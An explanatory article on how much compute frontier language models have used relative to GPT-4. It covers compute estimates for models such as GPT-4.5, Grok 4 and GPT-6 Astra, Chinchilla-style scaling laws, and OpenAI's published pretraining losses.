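# What models trained with far more compute than GPT-4 can do, and how reliably they do it

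## What does it mean to train a model with 10 or 100 times GPT-4's compute?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is one, as are the models that now run ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The program's output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called *parameters*, rather than on rules written by its developers. A training procedure changes these numbers a little at a time until the program does its task well. The total amount of arithmetic this takes is the model's *training compute*, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single multiplication or addition of two numbers.

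In 2023 and 2024, AI forecasters often framed their work around what a model trained with 10 or 100 times GPT-4's compute would be able to do, and how reliably.

### Counting the operations

Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, the model receives passages from an enormous body of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this for trillions of tokens.

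The cost is easy to estimate. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so reading a token costs about two operations per parameter. Working out how every parameter should change (the "backward pass") costs about twice as much again, or four more operations. That makes six:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out this derivation; Epoch AI is a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models. Many newer models send each token through only part of the network, and for those N counts only the active part.

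*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training took about 6×10^23 FLOP (6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion). An older model, Gopher, took about the same amount of compute but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a large range of tests, so even in 2022 the amount of training compute alone did not determine how good a model would be.

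Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. By that rule, a model trained with ten times the compute should have a little over three times as many of each, and one trained with a hundred times the compute should have ten times as many.

### GPT-4 as a unit

OpenAI has never confirmed how much compute it used to train GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. The commonly used figure, 2.1×10^25 FLOP, is Epoch AI's estimate, based on second-hand reports of the training hardware and the length of the run. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of its "speculative" class of estimates, for which the 90% range extends a factor of about 31 in either direction, though its list of the largest models labels the same figure "low-precision". Using this estimate,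 ten times GPT-4's compute is about 2×10^26 FLOP and a hundred times is about 2×10^27, but both numbers are rough. If the estimate were off by up to a factor of three, ten times GPT-4's compute could be anywhere from about 7×10^25 to 6×10^26 FLOP.

A training run of 2×10^26 operations, ten times GPT-4's compute, would take about 58 days on 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that AI companies bought in huge numbers from 2023 on. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, at the 16-bit precision common in training. Large training runs reach only 30 to 50% of that peak because chips spend time waiting for memory and for one another. At 40%, one chip does about 4×10^14 useful operations a second and 100,000 chips do 4×10^19, so the run takes about five million seconds. A run with a hundred times GPT-4's compute would need a million H100s for the same 58 days, or 100,000 for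 about 19 months.

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | H100 chips needed to finish in 58 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1×10^23 | 175 billion | 300 billion | about 160 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 5.9×10^23 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | about 290 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 2×10^25 | not public | not public | 10,000 |
| 10 times GPT-4 | 2×10^26 | 1.3 trillion | 26 trillion | 100,000 |
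| 100 times GPT-4 | 2×10^27 | 4.1 trillion | 82 trillion | 1,000,000 |

The last two rows assume Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for getting the most out of a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use may prefer to train a smaller model on more text, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

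These quantities of hardware exist. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-scale runs every month. At that rate, the site would need about two weeks for a run with 10 times GPT-4's compute and a little over four months for one with 100 times. GPT-4's own run lasted 90 to 100 days. As for the million chips, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Broadcom's shipments of TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 at the equivalent of two million H100s. These figures don't show whether any developer has used that much hardware for one training run.

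GPT-4 took roughly 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, which *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists at 3.14×10^23 FLOP. Counted in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), a hundredfold increase over GPT-4 would be a somewhat larger step than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and a tenfold increase would be a little more than half of that step. In OpenAI's results on a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5, an intermediate model, scored in the bottom tenth of test takers and GPT-4 scored in the top tenth. Compute was not the only difference between those models, so these results can't be used to forecast the effect of a similar increase over GPT-4.

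### Loss, and what comes after pretraining

Pretraining has its own score, the *loss*. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model gets the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss on this token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is about 1.39 at 25%, 0.69 at 50% and zero at 100%. The pretraining loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average over every token of a text the model has not seen.

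*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures in November 2026. They include about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). This means the typical probability that the model gave to the right next token rose from about 37% to about 40%. That increase looks very small for two models that scored at opposite ends of the range on a bar exam. Forecasters like loss because it is precise and changes smoothly, but nobody can tell from a loss of 0.91 what a model can do. Loss also depends on the text used to measure it and on how the developer splits that text into tokens, so figures from different companies are hard to compare.

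Researchers measure a model's abilities with *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. When GPT-4 appeared, the standard benchmark was MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

*Reinforcement learning* (RL) follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks, a human or a program scores the attempts (for example, by checking whether code runs correctly), and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Claude's developer Anthropic, describes RL as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. RL contributed much less when GPT-4 was trained. OpenAI tested GPT-4 before and after RL on multiple-choice exam questions and found that the two versions performed equally well on average.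 It was therefore reasonable at the time to use pretraining compute as a proxy for a model's overall ability.

*Inference compute* is the computation used to run a finished model, and it is separate from training compute. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so inference compute grows with the length of the output. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 100-token answer uses about a hundred times as much as one that answers straight away. Two systems with the same training compute can perform very differently, depending on how much inference compute each one uses on a problem.

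*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference date, and is meant to put better methods and more operations on one scale. If a new method needs a tenth of the operations to reach the same result, a run of 2×10^25 FLOP with that method has the same raw compute as GPT-4 but ten times its effective compute. These gains can be large. The start-up Magic, in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), reported matching DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, using about a fiftieth of the operations. The multiplier can also vary with the scale of the run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers in which a method improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in one of 10^25. A statement about effective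 compute is therefore exact only if it specifies both the reference methods and the scale of the run.

### Being able to do a task and doing it reliably

A model can be capable of a task and still fail at it most of the time. The GPT-4 report describes how OpenAI predicted, before training had finished, how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems. OpenAI extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The method required every model in the comparison to solve every problem at least once, given enough attempts. So even the small models could sometimes solve these problems, and more compute raised the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed.

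If a model's pass rate on a programming problem is 5%, it has a better than 99% chance of producing at least one correct program in a hundred attempts. That is useful to someone who can test all hundred and keep one that works, but someone who takes the first answer will get a wrong one 19 times out of 20.

*Reliability* is how consistently a model succeeds at tasks it is able to do. *Robustness* is how well its performance holds up when the input is reworded, unfamiliar or deliberately hostile. A model that solves a problem nine times in ten with the benchmark's wording, but four times in ten when the problem is rephrased, is fairly reliable on the original wording but not robust. A benchmark score alone usually doesn't show how reliable or robust a model is. A score of 70% could mean that the model always solves the same 70% of the problems, or that it solves each problem seven times in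 ten.

### Why forecasters measured from GPT-4

GPT-4 was the strongest publicly available model when it was released. OpenAI showed that bigger models were partly predictable by forecasting GPT-4's final loss shortly after the run began, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. The company wrote that accurately predicting future capabilities was important for safety and hoped it would become a common goal in the field. Lawmakers had a similar interest. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes how ever larger training runs have made models more capable and increased the risks to society. Regulators can also set a limit on compute before anyone knows what a model can do. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites two such limits. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP, about half of GPT-4's estimated compute, and the United States'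 AI Diffusion Framework uses 10^26 FLOP, about half of ten times GPT-4's compute.

Training runs with 10 or 100 times GPT-4's compute did not look far off. In a study of whether scaling could continue to 2030, Epoch AI found that data centre campuses already under discussion would have enough power for runs of 10^28 to 3×10^29 FLOP, which is 500 to 15,000 times GPT-4's compute.

All of this treated training compute as a fair proxy for capability, but it has since become a less reliable one. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's comparison of two later OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that summarises results on many benchmarks. The two models have almost identical pretraining losses, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o3 scores 149. Large-scale RL accounts for much of that difference. Raw compute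 has also turned out lower than outsiders assumed. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. That is under five times the GPT-4 estimate, and so less than even the tenfold run that forecasters were asking about in 2023, yet these models are far more capable than GPT-4. Other developers have trained models with more than ten times GPT-4's compute.

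## Has anyone trained a model on that scale, and what came of it?

At least three models probably took more than ten times as much compute to train as GPT-4: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, released in 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Astra took about 45 times GPT-4's compute, its highest estimate for any model in its database. No publicly known training run has reached a hundred times GPT-4's compute.

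| Model | Developer | Release | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | 1 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 6.4×10^25 | 3 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6×10^26 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 1.5×10^26 | 7 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | about 5×10^26 | 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | about 9.4×10^26 | 45 |

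GPT-4.5 is on this list because OpenAI was aiming for ten times GPT-4's compute, about three times what Epoch AI estimated it used. The seven largest estimates in Epoch AI's database, as charted by Our World in Data, are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. The list is incomplete because about half of the 1,102 models that Epoch AI counts as notable have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, so a larger run than Astra's could exist.

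Epoch AI uses the developer's figure for training compute if there is one. Otherwise it estimates compute from the model's size and data, or from the hardware and the length of the run, as it did for GPT-4. When it knows none of this, it may compare the model's benchmark scores with those of other models. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* gives the 90% range as a factor of 3 either way for a "confident" estimate and a factor of 10 for a "likely" one. If Astra's estimate were only "likely", its 90% range would be 4.5 to 450 times GPT-4's compute.

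OpenAI's disclosures about its hardware make the middle of that range plausible. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). These were Nvidia's Blackwell chips, each of which does about two and a half times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100. At 40% of peak speed, 100,000 of them would take about 109 days to do 9.4×10^26 operations, a little longer than GPT-4's own run, but a run half as long would fit the public facts equally well.

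### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, in effect as a test of what additional pretraining could still achieve. The web page *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, as saying that OpenAI was "aiming for another 10x jump". No single cluster had enough chips available, so OpenAI spread the training run over several. GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time.

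GPT-4.5 was clearly better than GPT-4o but was not OpenAI's best model. Epoch AI gives it about 138 on its capabilities index, against 129 for GPT-4o, 143 for o1 and 141 for o3-mini. Both o1 and o3-mini were already out when GPT-4.5 was released. They are *reasoning models*, trained with RL to work through a problem at length before answering. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which he calls "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view. In July 2025, less than five months after the release, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models.

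Many people concluded that scaling had stopped working. News outlets had been saying so since the autumn of 2024, when AI companies were reportedly gaining too little from extra pretraining compute to justify the expense, and GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm it.

Others thought that GPT-4.5 did about as well as anyone should have expected from pretraining alone, and that it lacked the RL behind o1 and o3-mini. tmychow tested the first half of this claim in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, using Meta's Llama 3 models. Meta released eight text-only versions within eight months, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Because the models came out so close together, better methods can explain little of the difference between them, so they give a rough trend for benchmark performance against pretraining compute. When extended from GPT-4 to a model with ten times the compute, the trend gave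 predictions for GPT-4.5 that were about right or slightly too low.

This is decent evidence that pretraining still worked, but it is weaker than it looks because the Llama trend holds methods nearly constant. GPT-4.5 came two years after GPT-4 and should have benefited from better data and training methods as well as more compute, and a model with both advantages ought to beat the trend comfortably.

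The comparison also assumes that OpenAI achieved a tenfold increase in compute. If the increase was only threefold, as Epoch AI estimated, GPT-4.5 did much better than the trend. But Epoch AI appears to have inferred that estimate from GPT-4.5's benchmark scores, so it can't be used to test whether those scores fit the trend, because low scores would themselves produce a low compute estimate. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) later put GPT-4.5's training cost slightly below the roughly $500 million it estimates for Grok 4, which fits a tenfold increase much better than a threefold one.

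The two readings are compatible. More pretraining probably did make GPT-4.5 better, but few customers had reason to pay its price when RL was producing larger gains for less money.

### After GPT-4.5

Each new generation of GPT had taken roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less than GPT-4.5.

In Epoch AI's explanation, most language models had received about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training, which is everything afterwards, including RL. In September 2024 the first reasoning models showed that much more post-training was worthwhile, and tripling it added little to the budget because it had been such a small share. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, the new techniques could match a model's performance with a tenth of the pretraining. In its illustration, a developer that had been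 spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could cut pretraining to $20 million, keep post-training at $2 million, and get the same result.

OpenAI could in principle have applied these techniques to GPT-4.5. But RL requires the model to attempt many tasks, which is slow and expensive with a large model, and OpenAI would have needed more experiments and training tasks than it had. It was also under pressure to release something soon because Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding. GPT-5's lower compute figure covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute, which includes experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

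xAI's Grok 4 was the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of until Astra, but it was not clearly the best model even in the summer it came out. It scored 147 on Epoch AI's index, above Claude Opus 4's 143 but below the 150 of GPT-5, which came out a month later. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that xAI had "tried to brute force their way to a result". More broadly, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release took less than three times GPT-4's compute, by Epoch AI's estimates, even though the largest runs were growing about fivefold a year.

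Epoch AI expected the fall in compute to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, and at that rate it would soon make up much of the total. Tripling it would then nearly triple the total. Epoch therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-4.5, and was almost certainly right. Its estimate for Astra is about 15 times its estimate for GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5 really had ten times GPT-4's compute, the estimate for Astra is still more than four times GPT-4.5's compute.

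Astra was also a very strong model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level maths problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives it 166 on Epoch AI's index, two points more than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, it trailed Fable 5.1 by three points. Astra soon lost the overall lead to Claude Fable 5.2, which had scored 174 by November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Fable 5.2's training compute is not public, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it beat Astra with a bigger training run or a more efficient one.

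### Anthropic's correction

Outsiders can rarely check their estimates of training compute, but in December 2026 Kaplan said that most of that year's Claude models used under 10^26 operations and that public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, also quotes the detail that many of the models "used considerably less". The total includes reinforcement learning, so it does not leave out a large second stage of training.

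Vladimir Nesov, who publishes his own compute estimates, replied to backslashN that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have taken more than 10^26 FLOP to train, and probably Claude Opus 5.5 too. But he now guesses that Anthropic trained the Claude Opus 4 series with the equivalent of 25,000 H100s, down from his earlier estimate of about 50,000.

Estimates of training compute based on benchmark scores can be too high because developers find ways to get the same scores with less compute. Epoch AI takes models whose compute it knows, fits a curve relating score to compute for each benchmark, and uses the curves to estimate another model's compute from its scores. The final estimate is the median over all benchmarks. When Epoch AI tried this on models with known compute, it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and its estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6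 times the true figure. The curves come from models of a certain period, so if a later developer reaches the same scores with a third of the operations, the estimate will be three times too high. Epoch AI knew about this problem and declined to use the method for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, partly because the model was too recent. It does not use the method for reasoning models either.

The estimate of 1.5×10^26 for Claude Opus 4 has a different weakness. Epoch AI started from a range for an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assumed that later Claude models were larger, and noted that Opus 4 might be comparable to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. That was a sensible guess in 2025, and Epoch AI labelled it speculative. Kaplan's statement covers only models released in 2026, so it doesn't directly contradict the estimate. Still, it would be odd for Opus 4 to have used that much compute if most of its more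 capable successors used less than 10^26.

The figures for xAI are better supported, because Epoch AI based them on hardware, training time and the company's own statements. But they still depend on how training compute is defined. Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, although chips can do about twice as many 8-bit operations in the same time. It is also unclear whether a model's total should include the compute of a larger model that wrote training text for it, though arguably it should.

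We can therefore be fairly confident that Grok 3, Grok 4 and Astra were trained with much more compute than GPT-4. A comparison between Astra and a recent Claude model could easily be wrong by a factor of several, usually because it overestimates Claude's training compute. Forecasts based on such data contain the same error. In 2025 Epoch AI projected that about 30 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and Anthropic will have trained fewer of them than outsiders assumed.

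### Is a hundred times GPT-4's compute within reach?

A run of about 2×10^27 operations would be a little over twice the size of Astra's. Epoch AI's 2024 study of scaling to 2030 looked at four things that might prevent much larger runs than that:

- **Power.** One campus, or several linked ones, must supply electricity for all the chips.
- **Chips.** Factories can only increase their output of advanced processors and memory so fast.
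- **Data.** Larger models need more text, and the supply of good human writing is finite.
- **Latency.** Each training step has to pass through the model's layers in order, and the steps themselves must follow one another. Past a certain size, extra chips no longer make a run finish in a reasonable time.

The study concluded that training runs of about 2×10^29 FLOP, or 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, would probably be feasible by 2030. Of the four limits it considered, power was the tightest and latency the loosest. All four would allow runs using well over a hundred times GPT-4's compute.

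In 2025 the obstacle was a shortage of spare chips. You told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of that year, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000. OpenAI would have had to use about half its chips for three months, when it also needed them for experiments and for serving customers. You expected no new pretraining run of that size until 2027. Astra came close to 10^27 FLOP in September 2026, but Epoch AI's estimate for Astra counts all training, and You was talking only about pretraining.

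OpenAI plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for its next models, according to PC Gamer. If they are as fast as the Blackwell chips used for Astra, they could finish a run with 100 times GPT-4's compute in about two months. At the end of 2025 the largest data centre could do more than 20 GPT-4-scale runs a month, and Lee expected xAI's Colossus 2 to more than double that by the end of 2026. At 40 a month, Colossus 2 would need two and a half months for the hundredfold run. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a collection of Epoch AI's posts, predicts that no data centre will be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. By the end of that year, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should manage over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month, which would cut the time for a hundredfold run to less than two weeks.

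The leading companies can afford a run with 100 times GPT-4's compute. Grok 4 cost about $500 million for 5×10^26 operations, so such a run would cost about $2 billion at the same price per operation, and less on newer chips. Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026. It spent $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year.

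Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training run has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues, the largest run will pass a hundred times GPT-4's compute around March 2027. That trend will be hard to sustain. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest run grows twice as fast as the supply of chips, it must use a larger share of them every year, last longer, or both. At 2.5-fold growth, it would pass a hundred times GPT-4's compute only a few months later, around July 2027, but it would reach a thousand times in early 2030 instead of 2028.

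Developers may also decide to wait. Pachocki has proposed that AI companies adopt "common limits", based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and stay below each one until they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan also wants such shared measures, though he sees drawbacks in using loss. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov mentions a pretraining run that Anthropic has delayed until January 2027, and guesses that it will take about 1.5×10^27 operations, or 70 times GPT-4's compute.

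## How does prediction error fall as compute grows?

Pretraining loss falls as training compute grows, but each tenfold increase lowers it by less than the last. By the best-known formula, ten times GPT-4's compute would remove about a third of the loss that more training could remove, and a hundred times would remove a little over half. OpenAI's published losses have fallen less smoothly than the formula predicts, barely changing from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2025 and then dropping quickly in 2026.

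### The first scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues trained many small models, with up to about 1.5 billion parameters, and plotted the loss against model size, amount of text and compute. On logarithmic axes the points lay close to straight lines. This indicates a *power law*, in which multiplying the compute by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same fraction. The exponent for compute was about 0.05, so ten times the compute multiplied the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, and a hundred times multiplied it by about 0.79.

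Text is partly unpredictable, so no amount of compute can bring the loss to zero, although this law, taken literally, implies that enough compute would. Someone who has written "I really like" might continue with "chocolate" or a thousand other words, and even a perfect model could only give each word its correct probability.

The 2020 study also recommended that a developer with ten times as much compute make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. GPT-3, a large model trained on relatively little text, fits that advice. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues replaced it with their rule of equal growth. They attributed the difference partly to the *learning rate*, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, which developers lower over the course of a run. The 2020 study used losses measured partway through long runs, before the learning rate had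 come down. A run planned to end at that point would have reached a lower loss.

### A formula with a floor

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted this formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the pretraining loss.
- E is the *irreducible loss*, which would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite text. It reflects how unpredictable the text itself is.
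- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from having only N parameters.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from training on only D tokens.

E, A, B, α and β are constants estimated by the fit. The last two terms sum to the *reducible loss*, the part that a bigger training run can shrink.

To get loss as a function of compute alone, recall that C ≈ 6 × N × D. For a fixed C, a larger model leaves less compute for text, so the first term shrinks while the second grows. The best split is the point where a small shift in either direction no longer helps, and setting the derivative to zero gives

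α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Substituting D = C/(6N) and solving for N shows that the best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)), and the best number of tokens as C^(α/(α+β)). When these go back into the formula, both reducible terms turn out to shrink at the same rate:

L = E + K × C^(−αβ/(α+β))

where K is a constant. The power law of 2020 therefore survives, but it applies only to the loss above the floor.

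The original constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt*, Besiroglu, Erdil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recovered the data points from one of the original paper's charts and refitted the formula. The original constants fit those points poorly. They also contradicted the original paper's rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. At GPT-4's compute, they imply about 130 tokens per parameter, while the corrected constants imply about 17. Hoffmann's team later found that its fitting program had stopped too early.

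| | Original constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A and B | 406 and 411 | 482 and 2,085 |
| α and β | 0.34 and 0.28 | 0.35 and 0.37 |
| Exponent αβ/(α+β) | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Loss at GPT-4's compute | 1.83 | 1.90 |
| Loss at 10 times GPT-4's compute | 1.79 | 1.87 |
| Loss at 100 times GPT-4's compute | 1.76 | 1.85 |
| Reducible loss removed by 10 times the compute | 30% | 34% |
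| Reducible loss removed by 100 times the compute | 51% | 56% |

The total loss changes very little as compute grows, because most of it is irreducible. With the corrected constants, the reducible loss at GPT-4's compute is only about 0.08. A hundredfold increase in compute cuts that by 0.046 and raises the typical probability of the right next token from 15.0% to 15.7%.

These losses apply to the mixture of web pages, books and other text on which Hoffmann and colleagues trained their models. They are not estimates of GPT-4's own loss, and OpenAI's figures for code are much lower because code is easier to predict. The table extrapolates the formula far beyond the runs used to fit it, which used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI's successful forecast of GPT-4's final loss gives some support for extrapolating that far, because it used a formula of the same shape. But OpenAI kept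 its methods fixed across the runs behind that forecast, which nobody does over several years.

### What bends the curve

The formula assumes that fresh text never runs out. If a developer could get only the 7.7 trillion tokens that are optimal at GPT-4's compute under the corrected constants, using a hundred times the compute to train a larger model would remove 41% of the reducible loss instead of 56%. Even an infinitely large model would remove only 51%, because the term B/D^β would not change.

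A developer can also train on the same text several times. Muennighoff, Rush, Barak and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that up to four passes are almost as good as new text, and that the benefit then fades. In their formula, U unique tokens with R repeats after the first pass are worth about

U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

fresh tokens. Ten trillion tokens read four times are worth about 37 trillion. Read 40 times, they are worth about 150 trillion instead of 400 trillion, and no number of passes would bring them above 160 trillion. The experiments behind this used models of up to 9 billion parameters, so the exact numbers may not hold for much larger ones.

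Better methods make the loss fall faster, because they give a run more effective compute. Changes to the training text can also lower the loss on a particular test without making the model better in general. For example, adding more code to the training mix will lower the loss on code.

Some companies deliberately stay above the curve to get smaller models that are cheaper to run. Developers can also raise a model's measured loss without making the finished product worse. Kaplan lists several ways to do this in an essay arguing against using loss to limit the pace of AI development. They include changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining and adding a second training objective alongside next-token prediction, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report on the essay by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. A company that changed such training choices between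 two generations of models could see a jump in its curve that had little to do with compute.

### OpenAI's record

In November 2026, Pachocki published losses for 13 base models, which are models that have only been pretrained. OpenAI measured all of them on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data.

| Model | Date | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
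|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

OpenAI plotted these losses against dates. Raschka would like to see them plotted against training compute, which would directly test the scaling laws, but OpenAI has not published that plot.

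In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the loss over time, meeting in February 2026 (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. The fall from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have taken almost seven years at the earlier rate and less than one at the later rate. The fit leaves out the internal model, which is sensible because a company can measure an unreleased model months before it would otherwise appear on the chart.

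A scaling law predicts that if compute grows by the same factor every year, the reducible loss shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the yearly drop in loss should get smaller.

The break in the trend is more certain than the exact ratio between the two slopes. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports that METR's estimates of the ratio range from about four to ten, depending on the fit. Because the earlier slope is so small, small changes in it have a large effect on the ratio. If it had been 0.035 a year, the later slope would be only about four and a half times as steep. The earlier line also averages two different periods. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss dropped clearly from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 but differed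 little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Starting the line at GPT-4 would make the contrast with 2026 even sharper.

### Could the acceleration be an artefact?

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape comes from the way OpenAI measured it. For example, newer models train with more emphasis on code, so a test made of code may exaggerate their progress.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, checked this on 19 reasoning models whose base models anyone can download. He measured their loss on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture, using only material newer than the models' training data. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, so a model that was good at predicting code was usually also good at predicting other text. This is only weak evidence against Ord's worry, because the models ranged from 8 billion to a trillion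 parameters, and size alone would make the losses rise and fall together. The correlation could easily be this strong even if one company had shifted moderately towards code.

The *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens, is another possible source of error. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the published losses may not correct for the change. If a new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and an equally good model's loss per token rises from 0.91 to about 0.96. That increase exceeds the whole difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. An uncorrected switch could therefore have hidden real progress in 2023 and 2024, making the long flat stretch look flatter than it was. It could not have produced the drop in 2026, two years after the switch, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers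 again and that change lowered the loss per token.

OpenAI also admits that its sample of held-out code is small. This matters less because it tested every model on the same sample, so an unusually difficult file raises every model's loss and leaves most of the differences between models intact. A small sample can still be unrepresentative, for instance if it happens to contain a lot of the kind of code that newer models predict best.

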